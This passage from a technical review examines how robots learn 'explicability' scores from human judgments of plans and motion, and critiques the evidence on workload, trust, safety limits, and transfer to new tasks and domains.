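The written model behind the car's plans may not match what most drivers wanted at a four-way stop. According to the published questionnaire tally, 15 of 20 drivers wanted the car to wait until the intersection was clear, and 5 wanted it to cross when its turn came. But Kulkarni and colleagues write that the answers favored crossing in turn, and they built the model that way. Either the tally is reversed or the planner was designed to produce behavior that most of the drivers had not chosen. The test participants still preferred the planner's plans in every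 problem, perhaps because other rules, such as those about signals, mattered more.

Nine people judged the delivery robot's plans for eight new problems by looking at pictures of the stages of each delivery. They gave higher scores to plans in which the robot carried cups and electronic devices separately than to the cost-optimal plans, in which it carried them together. The plans with separate carrying all had higher costs. People gave the lowest scores to plans in which the robot stacked cups on top of devices.

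It is hard to tell whether people gave those low scores out of surprise or disapproval. Balancing a cup on a laptop is a bad idea even if people expect the robot to do it. This difference matters for the claim that the score measures expectations, though it hardly matters to a designer who wants to avoid spilled coffee.

Length may also have raised the scores of the longer delivery plans. In the simplified delivery described earlier, carrying both items together took five actions and carrying them separately took seven. If a participant objected to exactly one action in each plan, the scores would be 0.80 and 0.86, even though the plans were equally odd. Kulkarni and colleagues report only fractions, not the counts of inexplicable actions that would show whether this happened. The block-tower study is less affected because the more explicable plan in its illustrated problem has fewer actions,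 so length would lower that plan's score relative to the other's.

### What did learning add?

None of the three studies compares a learned score with an unlearned one, though each domain had simple alternatives. For the block towers, a designer could have the planner treat all blocks as equally heavy. This rule requires no labels, and in the illustrated problem it would produce the obvious plan. Zhang and colleagues could identify problems where plans were likely to look odd, so they already understood much of what causes this in the domain.

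For the delivery robot, the rule could be never to put a cup and a device on the tray together. For the car, the rules could come from the questionnaire, in which all 20 drivers agreed that the car must signal before it changes lanes and 18 agreed that it should signal when it turns at a four-way stop. A planner could make signaling a precondition for both maneuvers and then minimize plan cost as usual.

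The designer writes the human's model before any learning starts, so the gain over cost-optimal plans combines the effects of that model, the three distances and the regression. Measuring the effect of the regression alone requires another comparison. Kulkarni and colleagues could have replaced the random forest with the plain sum of the distances, which the method already uses to find the closest expected plan. If people had liked the resulting plans just as much, the annotators' scores would not have improved the choice of plan.

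The existing block-tower problems are poorly suited to showing an advantage of learning. With 97.3% of actions already explicable, a better method could gain at most 2.7 percentage points. A simple rule might do as well as the labeler or worse. A useful test would need problems in which people's expectations depend on several things, so that an obvious rule gets some of them wrong.

Only Zakershahrak and Zhang also compare against plans that people made by directing the robot, and their scores are probably the labeler's own predictions. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a study in which people compare plans made with a learned score to plans made with an unlearned distance or a hand-written rule.

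The block-tower result is still better than this gap might suggest. The labeler was trained on 23 plans for three-block towers, probably labeled by the researchers themselves. The planner it guided produced plans, including some for taller towers, that 13 other people found almost entirely sensible. Their ratings would probably have been lower if the training labels had differed greatly from other people's judgments, if the labeler had handled new problems badly, or if the search had often failed to find plans the robot could carry out.

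A rule is also easy to write for blocks because the observer is missing only one fact, the blocks' weight. Learning is meant for domains where nobody can name the missing facts. If the equal-weight rule matched the labeler on block towers, that would not count against learning in harder domains, because this experiment would not have tested it there.

### From ratings to workload and trust

Zhang and colleagues present the block-tower setup as a model of a factory where robots work beside people, and argue that explicable plans would let those people concentrate on their own tasks. However, the participants had no tasks of their own. They watched videos and labeled actions, and the researchers did not measure their workload, reaction time or trust. In the 2015 preprint, they acknowledge that participants only observe, and suggest close teamwork as an extension. Kulkarni and colleagues give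 cognitive load and safety as reasons for their method, but they also measure only how explicable people find the plans.

Suitable questionnaires already existed. *Plan or not* (2014), a study of people working with a remote robot, used 17 questions to measure mental workload, situation awareness and trust, among other things. Teams performed better when the robot had a planning capability, but participants reported no difference in mental workload, so one benefit may not bring another.

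Later studies did measure workload and trust, though with explicability computed from a model of the observer that the researchers had written, not learned from annotators' labels. Hanni and Zhang ran one with 60 online participants and a taxi that had to collect four of eight guests. Distant guests paid double. The participants were told it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but the traffic was actually heavy. Each participant saw one of three schedules:

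| Schedule | Explicability score | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for heavy traffic | 0.123 | 5.2 |
| Explicable, assuming fixed expectations | 0.161 | −2.4 |
| Active explicable, allowing for changing expectations | 0.143 | 4.2 |

The active explicable schedule produced a lower workload than the optimal one on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire (p = 0.016). It also produced a lower workload than the ordinary explicable schedule (p = 0.064), but this difference counts as significant only because Hanni and Zhang set the threshold at 0.10. They report no test of the ordinary explicable schedule against the optimal one, which is the comparison closest to the three studies above.

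A higher explicability score did not always mean a lower workload in this experiment, since the highest-scoring schedule was not the easiest to supervise. That schedule also lost money and left participants with the false impression that traffic was light, which shows that a plan can fit people's expectations and still leave them misinformed.

The evidence on trust is more favorable. Zahedi and Sreedharan (2021), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, had 79 people, nearly all of them students, supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot and stop it if necessary, or label images for extra points. After each round, they answered four questions about trust. Trust rose significantly from the first round to the last among participants whose robot always chose the explicable plan, but did not change significantly among those whose robot always chose the cost-optimal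 plan, where it ended at 0.385 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In three of the four tasks in this study, the cost-optimal plan was impossible on the map the participants had, so the robot would have seemed to be making a mistake. Participants had also been told to expect the shortest path. Some of the difference in trust may therefore reflect apparent failure, which is much more jarring than an unnecessary detour. Zahedi and Sreedharan also excluded anyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, and people who trusted it early on were the most likely to stop watching.

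Another group in the same study supervised a robot that used explicable plans while trust was low and cost-optimal plans once trust was high. Trust in this robot reached 0.74 by the last round. Its total cost, including the time people spent watching, averaged about 156, compared with 3,170 for the robot that was always explicable. Much of that gap probably comes from the task reserved for the highest level of trust, where the explicable plan cost 500 and the cost-optimal plan cost 19.

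## Can such scores be learned for continuous motion?

The scores described so far rely on plans made of separate, named actions, which a drone's flight path doesn't have. People couldn't sensibly judge a tenth of a second of flight, and scores for such short slices would depend on where the path was cut. Researchers instead ask people about longer stretches of motion and fit a function that gives a value to each moment.

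Motion may not need a learned score. Kulkarni et al. and Chakraborti et al. think a designer can simply assume that people expect short, direct paths. In a thesis on robot motion, Dragan (2015) models observers as expecting rational action toward a known goal.

People share many preferences about robot motion. In *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024), a web experiment with 930 people, participants preferred smooth movements to nervous ones, and most preferences varied little with age, education or experience with robots. They also preferred the robot to approach from the side rather than straight toward them, so the shortest path is not always the one people want. However, people's preferences may differ from their expectations.

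The straight-line default also doesn't account for what the robot is carrying, such as the cup or the knife in Zhang and colleagues' example. A designer can add the object to the description of the state, but only after realizing that it matters. Observers' beliefs about the robot's abilities matter too. An observer who thinks a robot will slip on ice expects it to go around, even if the detour is long.

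### A score for the whole range of a robot's motion

Gong and Zhang designed Explicable Policy Search for robots that learn by trial and error. Such a robot has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and it adjusts the policy to earn more of a reward that a designer has written. The observer may have a different reward in mind and different beliefs about the dynamics, meaning how likely each next state is after an action. The robot looks for the policy that maximizes

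expected total reward + λ · score

where λ is a weight, much like α in task planning. The score compares two probability distributions over trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions). One, p_R, describes what the robot actually does, and the other, p_H, describes what the observer expects:

score = −KL(p_R ‖ p_H) = −E[ log p_R(τ) − log p_H(τ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and E is the average over the robot's own trajectories τ. The score is 0 when the two distributions are identical and negative otherwise, with no lower limit, so it can't be read as a fraction of explicable behavior.

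Suppose a drone has only two routes, and the observer expects the straight one with probability 0.8 and the curved one with probability 0.2. A drone that always flies straight scores log 0.8, or −0.22, and one that always takes the curve scores log 0.2, or −1.61. A drone that flies straight on 80% of trips and takes the curve on the rest gets the best possible score, 0.

Gong and Zhang want this result because they think a robot should follow each trajectory as often as the person expects it to. That requirement is debatable for someone who watches a single trip, because the straight route is always less surprising to them.

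### Why one learned function is enough

Neither the observer's beliefs about the dynamics nor the policy the observer expects is available to the robot. Learning both from human feedback would be difficult, but the score doesn't require them separately. The observer's probability for a trajectory is

p_H(τ) = ρ(s₀) · Πₜ T_H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π_H(aₜ | sₜ)

Here ρ(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, T_H is the probability the observer gives to the next state, and π_H is the probability the observer gives to the robot's action. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

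log p_H(τ) = log ρ(s₀) + Σₜ [ log T_H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + log π_H(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The two unknowns appear only as a sum at each step. Gong and Zhang call that sum u, the surrogate reward. Substituting it into the score gives

score = E[ Σₜ u ] + entropy of the dynamics + entropy of the policy

Entropy measures how random something is, and the robot can estimate both entropies from its own experience. The starting-state terms cancel because the robot and the observer agree on where the robot starts. The robot therefore needs to learn only the surrogate reward from people.

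For example, one observer thinks there is a 0.8 probability that a robot will choose to drive past a pit and a 0.5 probability that it will then stay on the path. Another thinks the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, respectively. In both cases u is log 0.4, or −0.92, so the robot should treat the two observers alike. A designer therefore can't tell from u whether the robot's choice or its result would surprise people.

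Gong and Zhang write u as a function of the state and action, although log T_H also depends on the next state. This works for the score because averaging over the true next states leaves a quantity that depends only on the state and action. It is less exact when annotators compare two particular recordings, since a rare gust of wind may be what surprised them.

As a side effect, the entropy of the dynamics rewards the robot for going where outcomes are more random, which would draw a car slightly toward slippery roads. The robot's choices matter less in such places, so a mismatch with the expected policy lowers the score less.

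### Learning from choices between segments

The program fits the surrogate reward to annotators' choices between pairs of segments, which it models with a logistic formula:

P(first segment chosen) = exp(Σ u₁) / [ exp(Σ u₁) + exp(Σ u₂) ]

Suppose the current values of u are −0.2, −0.5 and −0.3 along the first segment and −0.9, −1.1 and −0.5 along the second. The totals are −1.0 and −2.5, so the predicted probability that an annotator picks the first is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. Training minimizes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the annotator picks the first segment and 1.70 if they pick the second. In the second case, training will change u considerably.

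The predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the totals, so adding 10 to every value of u would not change them for segments of equal length. Gong and Zhang therefore normalize the learned values. Normalizing also discards their original scale, so the designer has to find a suitable λ by experiment.

The formula also assumes that annotators choose each segment in proportion to how probable they think it is. An annotator who always picks the more expected segment, even when the difference is small, would make the fitted values too extreme.

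### Pits, ice and sand

Gong and Zhang first tested the method in four simulated scenes, using a program that simulated a mistaken observer, rather than human participants, to supply the choices. In each scene, the robot moves around a 7 by 7 area by choosing a speed and an angle, and random noise disturbs every move. The robot earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for falling into a pit, and loses 1 for each step.

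In the first two scenes, the simulated observer wrongly believes that the robot is more likely to fall when it is near the pit. The robot trained with Explicable Policy Search takes a detour around the pit that is neither the shortest route nor the one the observer expects.

In the other two scenes, the robot chooses between an icy road and a sandy road. The observer believes the robot slips on ice and handles sand easily, so expects it to take the sandy road. In the third scene, the robot is actually good on ice and gets stuck on sand, and it takes the icy road despite what the observer expects. In the fourth, sand only slows it down, and it takes the sandy road. Gong and Zhang add in an appendix that when the observer has no mistaken beliefs, the robot behaves as if it had been trained on the designer's reward alone.

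The method was compared with three others. One uses only the designer's reward, one uses only the observer's choices, and the third, policy shaping, trains a policy on each and multiplies the two policies' action probabilities. Multiplying fails when the policies conflict. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, both actions end up with a probability of 0.5 after normalizing, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

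Most of the published explicability scores are well above zero, which is impossible for a negative KL divergence, and each is equal to or slightly below the method's average reward. The most likely explanation is that the published scores include the reward. The table gives the average reward and, in parentheses, the published score minus that reward.

| Scene | Explicable Policy Search | Designer's reward only | Observer's choices only | Policy shaping |
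|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit, first layout | 95.53 (−0.66) | 97.46 (−4.89) | 74.51 (−1.50) | 93.91 (−4.74) |
| Pit, second layout | 94.07 (−1.97) | 95.65 (−4.65) | 23.28 (−2.34) | 95.55 (−4.89) |
| Robot gets stuck on sand | 96.80 (−2.08) | 94.47 (−2.59) | −50.76 (−0.03) | −178.76 (−2.70) |
| Robot is slow on sand | 92.37 (−0.20) | 93.27 (−2.50) | 26.52 (−0.03) | 90.11 (0.00) |

Gong and Zhang report that their method, Explicable Policy Search, had the highest explicability score in every scene. If the numbers in parentheses are the real scores, that holds only for the two pits. On ice and sand, the method that uses only the observer's choices comes closer to the expectation but earns far less reward. Explicable Policy Search is still a good compromise between explicability and reward, which is its purpose. In the fourth scene, it gives up less than one point of reward to follow the expected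 road.

Whether the robot ignores the observer at the right times depends partly on the designer's choice of λ. Gong and Zhang set λ by hand for each scene, between 2.0 and 2.8, and found that higher values brought the robot closer to the observer's expectation. They also trained a separate robot in each scene, so they did not test whether a surrogate reward learned around one pit would be useful around another.

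### Braking on a sleety road

The study with people used a simulated highway where the car in front suddenly slows down and the self-driving car has to respond. The self-driving car's position and speed vary continuously, but it has only five actions (accelerate, brake, idle, steer left and steer right), so the human evidence doesn't cover continuous control.

Gong and Zhang recruited 15 people to provide training data and excluded one who failed an attention check. Although the participants were told that the road was sleety, 12 of the remaining 14 expected the car to brake effectively. The researchers wanted participants to hold this mistaken belief, because a car that simply met their expectation could crash. The participants also rated the importance of speed, lane following and distance from the car in front, and these ratings determined the designer's reward.

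New participants then watched three cars on a sleety road and rated each from 1 to 10. Eleven gave valid responses.

| Training | Behavior | Mean rating (standard deviation) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable Policy Search | Brakes, then changes lanes | 7.6 (2.4) | 11.0 |
| Designer's reward only | Changes lanes immediately | 5.0 (2.3) | 11.9 |
| Participants' choices only | Brakes and stays in its lane, dangerously close to the car in front | 5.9 (2.2) | 9.6 |

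The three averages differ significantly in a one-way analysis of variance (p = 0.037). That test assumes the 33 ratings are independent, but they came from 11 people who each rated all three cars. A test that compares each person's own ratings would have been appropriate, and its p-value could be smaller or larger.

The overall result also doesn't show which cars differ. If the ratings were independent, the reported averages and standard deviations would give a p-value of about 0.02 when comparing the explicable car with the one that changes lanes immediately, and about 0.10 when comparing it with the one that only brakes. So the evidence that combining the two rewards beats using people's choices alone is weak.

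A larger problem is that the ratings measured preference. Participants may have rated the explicable car higher because it looked careful, braking first and then avoiding the danger, and not because they had predicted that sequence. The training data may have the same weakness. The main paper describes the training question as one about expectation, but Gong and Zhang write in the appendix that participants selected their "preferred behavior" from each pair.

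### Limits on safety and task performance

With a weighted sum, a robot can make up for doing its task badly by being more explicable. In Safe Explicable Policy Search, Hanni and colleagues replace the weight λ with limits. The robot maximizes the total surrogate reward while keeping its expected task reward at least d₀ and its expected safety cost at most d₁. These limits are easier to choose than λ because a designer can express them in the units of the task.

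They also drop the two entropy terms. In the two-route example, this changes the best behavior from an 80–20 mix to always flying straight, which seems closer to what a person watching one flight would want.

The robot improves its policy in small steps. At each step, it uses a formula to estimate how a change would affect the surrogate reward, the task reward and the safety cost, and picks the best change that should respect the limits on task reward and safety cost. If the current policy already breaks a limit, the next step ignores explicability and reduces the violation.

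Hanni and colleagues assume that the surrogate reward is already available, so their experiments test the search and not the learning. In the first simulation, the robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The simulated user doesn't know about the hazards but thinks some boxes are fragile. A robot trained only for its task pushed a box aside, while robots trained on the user's expectations, or on a weighted sum of the two, drove through the hazards. The robot with limits avoided both the hazards and the boxes. None of the competing methods had a safety limit, so their violations were to be expected.

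A second simulation is more informative because every version has the safety limit. The user expects the robot to press two buttons on its way to the goal, but detours reduce task reward. Without the limit on task performance, the robot pressed both buttons and performed its task poorly. With that limit, it pressed only the nearer one.

Hanni and colleagues also had a robot arm set a table. The user expected the arm to put a cup nearby, but a glass was in the way. When the arm followed only the expectation, it knocked the glass over (the researchers had substituted an empty plastic bottle for the glass). With both limits, it gently pushed the glass aside and delivered the cup. A version with a weighted sum picked up the glass and moved it first, which took longer. No one asked people which behavior looked more expected, and some might find it strange for a robot to push a glass across the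 table.

The safety limit applies only to the average safety cost across trips. With the limit of 2.5 used in the button simulation, a robot could have a safety cost of 0 on nine trips and 25 on the tenth. The two limits can also conflict, so that no policy meets both.

### A model that handles new arrangements

Neither *Explicable Policy Search* nor its successor tests a learned score in a new scene. The most systematic such test comes from research on legibility, where the observer must infer which goal the robot is moving toward. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) trains an observer model for a robot arm that reaches for one of several cubes on a table.

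A neural network gives a value to each point on the arm's path, relative to one cube. The program adds up the values for each cube and converts the totals into probabilities that an observer would guess each cube. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities match a set of guesses. A designer could collect the guesses from people, but Wallkötter and colleagues used the output of four existing hand-written formulas.

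They trained the model on 100,000 paths from 250 tables with two, three, five or six cubes. They then tested it on new paths at the same tables, on tables with the cubes in new positions, and on tables with four or eight cubes.

| Hand-written formula | New paths | New positions | New number of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan | 93.8% | 89.5% | 92.2% |
| EffDist | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| FastApp | 97.2% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
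| Nikolaidis | 91.0% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

Accuracy fell by less than five percentage points in every case. Wallkötter and colleagues credit two design choices. The network uses positions measured relative to the cube, so it still works when the cube moves, and it processes one cube at a time, so the number of cubes makes no difference. A surrogate reward for explicability could use the same design. Measuring a robot's position relative to a pit, for example, might let the program reuse the learned values when the pit moves.

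The tests still used the same arm, the same task and a table with only cubes on it. The labels were also easier to learn than human judgments, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same path.

The model needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy, which Wallkötter and colleagues consider too many for people to label. A second model, which they trained on pairs of paths with the same logistic formula as Explicable Policy Search, needed about ten times as many. These numbers don't transfer directly to a highway with five actions, but they suggest that learning a detailed score from choices between segments takes many labels. The choices-only robots in the ice and sand scenes had trouble for a related reason. Gong and Zhang describe their learned surrogate reward as too uncertain to guide a robot alone, though useful alongside the designer's reward.

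### Learning from ratings of moving robots

Recent studies collect human ratings of motion, but few use them to change what a robot does. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), a robot learned to write all 52 uppercase and lowercase letters from human demonstrations. People then judged how human its handwriting motion looked, but their judgments were used to evaluate the robot, not to train it. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) similarly notes that earlier navigation researchers predicted how competent a robot would seem but did not use the prediction to adjust its motion as it drove.

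Much of the navigation work uses SEAN Together, a dataset in which 60 people followed a robot through a virtual warehouse. The program paused at random moments so they could rate how competent the robot was, how clear its intentions were and how surprising its behavior was. The dataset has 2,964 samples, each with eight seconds of motion.

Because labels are scarce, Tsoi, Munje and colleagues (2026), in *STARS*, first train a neural network without them to compress and reconstruct the relative movements of the robot and the people around it. A simple linear model then predicts three ratings, including surprise, from the compressed description. The researchers test it on people whose ratings it wasn't trained on and report highly competitive predictions. Surprise is the closest of the three ratings to explicability, but all the ratings come from one task in one warehouse.

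*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts whether a person will rate a robot's competence as high or low from how the robot turns and moves relative to the goal. The model was right 83.5% of the time for people left out of training, compared with 81.4% for a random forest. The paper leaves out surprise because people can be surprised pleasantly or unpleasantly. This is also a fair objection to explicability scores, which count every departure from expectation against the robot.

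Diehl and colleagues also use the model to improve motion. When it predicts low competence, they search for the smallest change in movement that should raise the chance of a high rating above 90%. Forty people rated videos of ten scenarios in which the model had correctly predicted low competence, and the average rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59 on a five-point scale. Another forty rated ten scenarios in which the original follower had thought the robot competent, and the average rose from 2.69 to 3.42.

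These are large gains from ratings of real motion, in scenarios outside the training data. But the model mostly favors turning toward the goal and driving straight to it, the default that Kulkarni and colleagues thought nobody would need to learn. Diehl and colleagues compared the new motions only with the original ones, so a simple rule for driving to the goal might have done as well. They also removed walls and pedestrians from the model to make the most of limited data, and in one of the 20 scenarios the improved robot headed toward a wall.

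## Do learned scores carry over to new tasks and new domains?

A learned score saves work only if it holds for plans that no annotator has judged. Those plans may closely resemble the training plans or have little in common with them. For a score learned from three-block towers, there are four steps of increasing difficulty:

1. New instances: the robot builds another three-block tower from a different starting arrangement.
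2. Larger instances: it builds a five-block tower.
3. A new kind of goal in the same domain, where a domain is the set of facts and actions that describe a type of problem: the robot takes a tower apart.
4. A new domain: it delivers coffee.

The table places the tests from earlier sections on this scale.

| Test | Training | Testing | Step reached | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover, predicting labels | 1,000 samples, 1–3 hidden goals | 100 new samples, up to 6 hidden goals | Larger instances | A labeling rule |
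| Rover, choosing plans | 1,900 samples, 1–3 hidden goals | New problems, up to 6 hidden goals | Larger instances | A labeling rule |
| Rover, building plans | Not reported separately | New problems, up to 6 hidden goals | Larger instances | Not reported |
| Block towers | 23 problems, 3 blocks high | 8 problems, 3–5 blocks high | Larger instances | 13 people |
| Search of a damaged building | 34 traces from 16 problems | 4 new problems, same number of rooms | New instances | Probably the labeler itself |
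| Simulated car | 40 plans for 16 problems | 13 new problems | New instances | 10 people |
| Delivery robot | About 20 plans for 13 problems | 8 new problems | New instances | 9 people |
| Pits, ice and sand | Choices in one scene | The same scene | None | A simulated observer |
| Highway | Choices about one braking situation | The same situation on a sleety road | New instances at most | 11 people |

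There is evidence for the first two steps, though people judged larger instances only for the block towers. In the rover tests, the grid stays the same size and the extra hidden goals make the plans longer. No test covers a new domain, and none clearly covers a new kind of goal. The car test may cover a new kind of goal, but Kulkarni and colleagues do not report whether its 13 test problems included maneuvers missing from the training problems.

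It is unclear whether the highway test measures transfer to new conditions, because Gong and Zhang describe it in two ways. In the main paper, they report telling the training participants that the road was sleety. In the appendix, they describe training feedback for a regular road and a test on a sleety one. If the appendix is right, the learned function carried over to a road where the car handles differently. This transfer may be easier than it seems, because the function describes people's expectations, and most participants expected the brakes to work well on sleet too.

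### What ties a sequence labeler to its domain

Task labels are the most obvious way a learned score is tied to its domain. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues note that the labeling method needs a set of task labels for each domain. "Collect", "store" and "observe" make sense for a rover but not for a car changing lanes. A designer can avoid this problem by asking only whether each action is explicable, as Zakershahrak and colleagues did.

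Action names are harder to replace. A conditional random field learns weights for features such as "navigate" or "the rover is at location 4". Suppose a designer applies the rover's labeler to a car, and none of the car's features appeared in the rover data. The labeler has no weights for those features, so only the weights that link neighboring labels affect its output. Plans of the same length then get the same most probable label sequence and therefore the same score, so the labeler can't rank them.

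A labeler trained on one kind of goal can mislabel plans for another, even if every name stays the same, because the plan features that Zhang and colleagues use leave out the goal. Suppose a robot lifts the top block off a tower and puts it on the table. An annotator would probably find this odd if the goal was to build a tower, and sensible if the goal was to take one apart. The features are identical in both cases, so a labeler trained on building would mark the action as odd in both. A designer could add the goal to the features, but the labeler would then need training plans with different kinds of goals to learn how the goal affects the labels.

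Regression on plan distances carries over better to a new goal because a planner recomputes the expected plans for each goal. An action that departed from the expected plans under the old goal can therefore be part of an expected plan under the new one.

### What renaming objects teaches

Third, learned scores can depend on the object names in the training plans, and researchers have tried to remove this dependence. Zhang and colleagues turned their 23 block problems into about 15,000 training samples by copying each plan with different object names. Zakershahrak and colleagues added 1,000 renamed copies for each of their 16 problems.

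Take a plan in which the robot puts block B on block A, takes B off again for no apparent reason, puts it back, and then puts C on top. An annotator marks the second action as odd. From this plan alone, a labeler could learn that taking a block off is odd, or that there is something odd about B. Three names can be arranged in six ways, which gives six versions of the odd action:

| Names of A, B and C in the copy | Odd action in the copy |
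|---|---|
| A, B, C | Take B off A |
| A, C, B | Take C off A |
| B, A, C | Take A off B |
| B, C, A | Take C off B |
| C, A, B | Take A off C |
| C, B, A | Take B off C |

Each name belongs to the removed block in two of the six copies, so the name no longer helps to predict the label, but the action of taking a block off still does. The labeler has learned that names don't matter, which is correct and useful.

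However, the six copies have the same actions in the same order. None shows the robot having to take a block off, for instance because the only available blocks are in an old tower. A labeler trained on these copies may label every such removal as odd. More copies won't correct this, because they don't show how people judge a different plan.

Renaming also doesn't enable the labeler to track individual blocks. If the labeler has a separate weight for each action and fact, training on all the renamed copies pushes the weights for "take B off" and "take C off" toward the same value. The labeler then can't distinguish removing the block the robot has just placed from removing a different one. A designer would have to add a feature for whether the removed block is the one just placed.

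A standard formula from survey statistics shows how little the copies add to the amount of independent evidence:

effective number of examples = N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here N is the total number of samples, m is the number of copies of each plan, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of those copies. The block set has about 650 copies of each plan. Renaming never changes a label, so ρ is 1 and the formula reduces to N / m = 15,000 / 650 ≈ 23. If the person who labeled a plan made a mistake, every copy of that plan repeats it.

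The number of informative examples may be even smaller. The cost-optimal plan differed from the most explicable one in only four of the 23 problems. If odd behavior appeared only in those problems, the labeler learned what an odd plan looks like from four cases, copied about 2,600 times in total.

The good result on taller towers is consistent with this. A five-block tower needs more repetitions of the same two actions, picking up a block and stacking it. A linear chain uses mainly neighboring actions, which are much the same in a tall tower as in a short one. Other domains may change more as they grow. In a larger building, for example, a robot has more ways around a blocked corridor, so people may disagree with it about the route as a whole.

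### Could a regression trained on cars score deliveries?

The three plan distances contain no task labels or action names. A program computes the fraction of shared actions the same way for car plans and delivery plans, so a regression trained on car plans can produce a score for a delivery plan. Kulkarni and colleagues had the data to test how well this works, but they trained a separate regression for each domain and report no test of one on the other's plans. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such a test.

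If the learned scores transferred successfully, the designer would no longer need annotators to score delivery plans, but would still have to write the human's model of the delivery robot.

There is a good reason to expect problems. In the lane-change example, the car signals only after it has squeezed over. Now suppose a delivery robot carries a full cup of coffee to a desk in three moves and puts the lid on when it arrives. The expected plan starts with the lid. If the human's model requires the lid to be on before the robot moves, the two cases have exactly the same structure:

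| | Car | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's plan | Squeeze, squeeze, squeeze, signal | Move, move, move, put on lid |
| Expected plan | Signal, squeeze, squeeze, squeeze | Put on lid, move, move, move |
| Distances (actions, links, states) | 0, 1/3, 3/4 | 0, 1/3, 3/4 |
| Possible human score | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The scores in the last row are invented but plausible. A driver might object only to the late signal, while someone watching an open cup of hot coffee might object to all three moves. The regression has to give both plans the same score because its inputs do not include the danger of a spill. If the cup were empty, people might not mind the late lid, but the distances would be the same.

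Plans with equal action distances can therefore differ in ways that matter to people, and a large distance can come from differences that people ignore. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* compares two 15-action plans for moving crates that are identical except that one uses truck 0 and the other truck 1. They share only 6 of their 24 distinct actions, so their action distance is 0.75. The late turn signal had an action distance of 0, though few drivers would consider it a smaller fault than using a different truck. Comparing the robot's plan with the closest expected plan solves the truck problem if both trucks have the same cost in the human's model. If one truck has even a slightly lower cost there, only that truck appears in the expected plans, and a plan that uses the other truck again has a distance of 0.75.

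The scale of the distances can change between domains too, because the state distance depends on how many facts the designer lists. A random forest also can't follow a trend beyond its training data. If it were trained only on car plans with state distances below 0.8, it would treat a delivery plan at 0.95 like one at 0.8.

The transferred score might still be useful if it ranked delivery plans correctly. A correct ranking is enough for a robot to choose between plans of equal cost, but to decide whether to make an extra trip, the robot also needs to know how much the score would rise, and that is more likely to be wrong in a new domain. The published results provide little evidence either way. Kulkarni and colleagues do not report the weights from their ridge regressions, so readers can't check whether the same distances mattered for cars and deliveries.

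### Keeping test plans out of the training data

Before testing a score on a new domain, researchers need a sound test within one domain. The main danger is that the same plan appears in both the training and test data. The car data has about four ratings of each plan. If a random fifth of the ratings go into the test set, each rating there has a 1 − 0.2³ chance, or about 99%, of having at least one other rating of the same plan in the training set.

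A model can do very well on such a test by memorizing plans. Suppose that 80% of the variation in scores comes from differences between plans and the rest from differences between annotators, and that the three distances are different for every plan but unrelated to explicability. A model could use the distances to identify each plan and predict the average of the other three people's scores. Its R² would be about 0.73, but it couldn't usefully predict the score of a plan it hadn't seen before.

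Renamed copies make the problem worse, because with 650 copies of each plan, a random split will almost certainly put copies of every plan in both the training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their block-tower test by creating new planning problems, and so did Zakershahrak and colleagues.

At a minimum, all ratings and copies of a plan should be kept together in either the training data or the test data. It is safer to keep all plans for the same problem together, because they share a starting state, a goal and usually many actions. The 40 car plans came from only 16 problems, so a split by plan would often leave a plan similar to a test plan in the training data. Researchers should also use only the training problems to choose settings such as the depth of a decision tree.

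*Event2Reward* (2026), a paper on robot rewards, tests a model's preferences on 46 successful and 93 failed robot trajectories that are not in the training data. All ten tasks are in the training data, though, and the paper describes the result as a same-task evaluation, not a test outside the training distribution.

Kulkarni and colleagues collected most of the data needed for a sound test of the learned scores on new car problems. Their regression model scored plans for 13 problems outside its training set, and ten people then scored plans for the same problems. The paper plots the two sets of scores in separate graphs but does not report how well they agree. A sound test would also include plans that the search did not select, since searching for high scores favors plans that the model overestimates.

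### An experiment that leaves out a whole domain

To test the fourth step, researchers could collect plans from five domains, such as the rover, block towers, cars, deliveries and building searches. Each domain might have ten problems with five plans per problem, including some deliberately odd ones. Several people would score every plan by answering the same question in every domain. The researchers would then train a score on four domains, use it unchanged on the fifth, and repeat this until each domain had been left out once.

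The result should be a rank correlation with human scores, because people may use the scale differently in each domain. Kendall's τ is easy to interpret:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Here n is the number of plans, C is the number of pairs the score orders as people do, and D is the number it orders the opposite way. Five plans form ten pairs. If C is 8 and D is 2, τ is 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random ordering gives 0 on average.

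The researchers should calculate τ separately for each problem and then average the results. A planner only chooses between plans for the same problem, so it doesn't benefit from a score that separates easy problems from hard ones. With five plans, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.41 under random ordering. Averaging over ten problems reduces this to 0.13, so a domain's average would have to be above about 0.25 to be clearly better than chance.

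The most important comparison is with an unlearned distance, such as the plain sum of the three plan distances, which has no training data that a new domain could make irrelevant. If the transferred score ranked plans no better than the plain sum, the annotators' judgments from the other four domains would have contributed nothing. If it did better in all five domains, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since a score with even odds in each domain would win all five with a probability of only 1/32. Comparing the transferred score with one trained on separate problems from the fifth domain would show how much accuracy was lost in the transfer.

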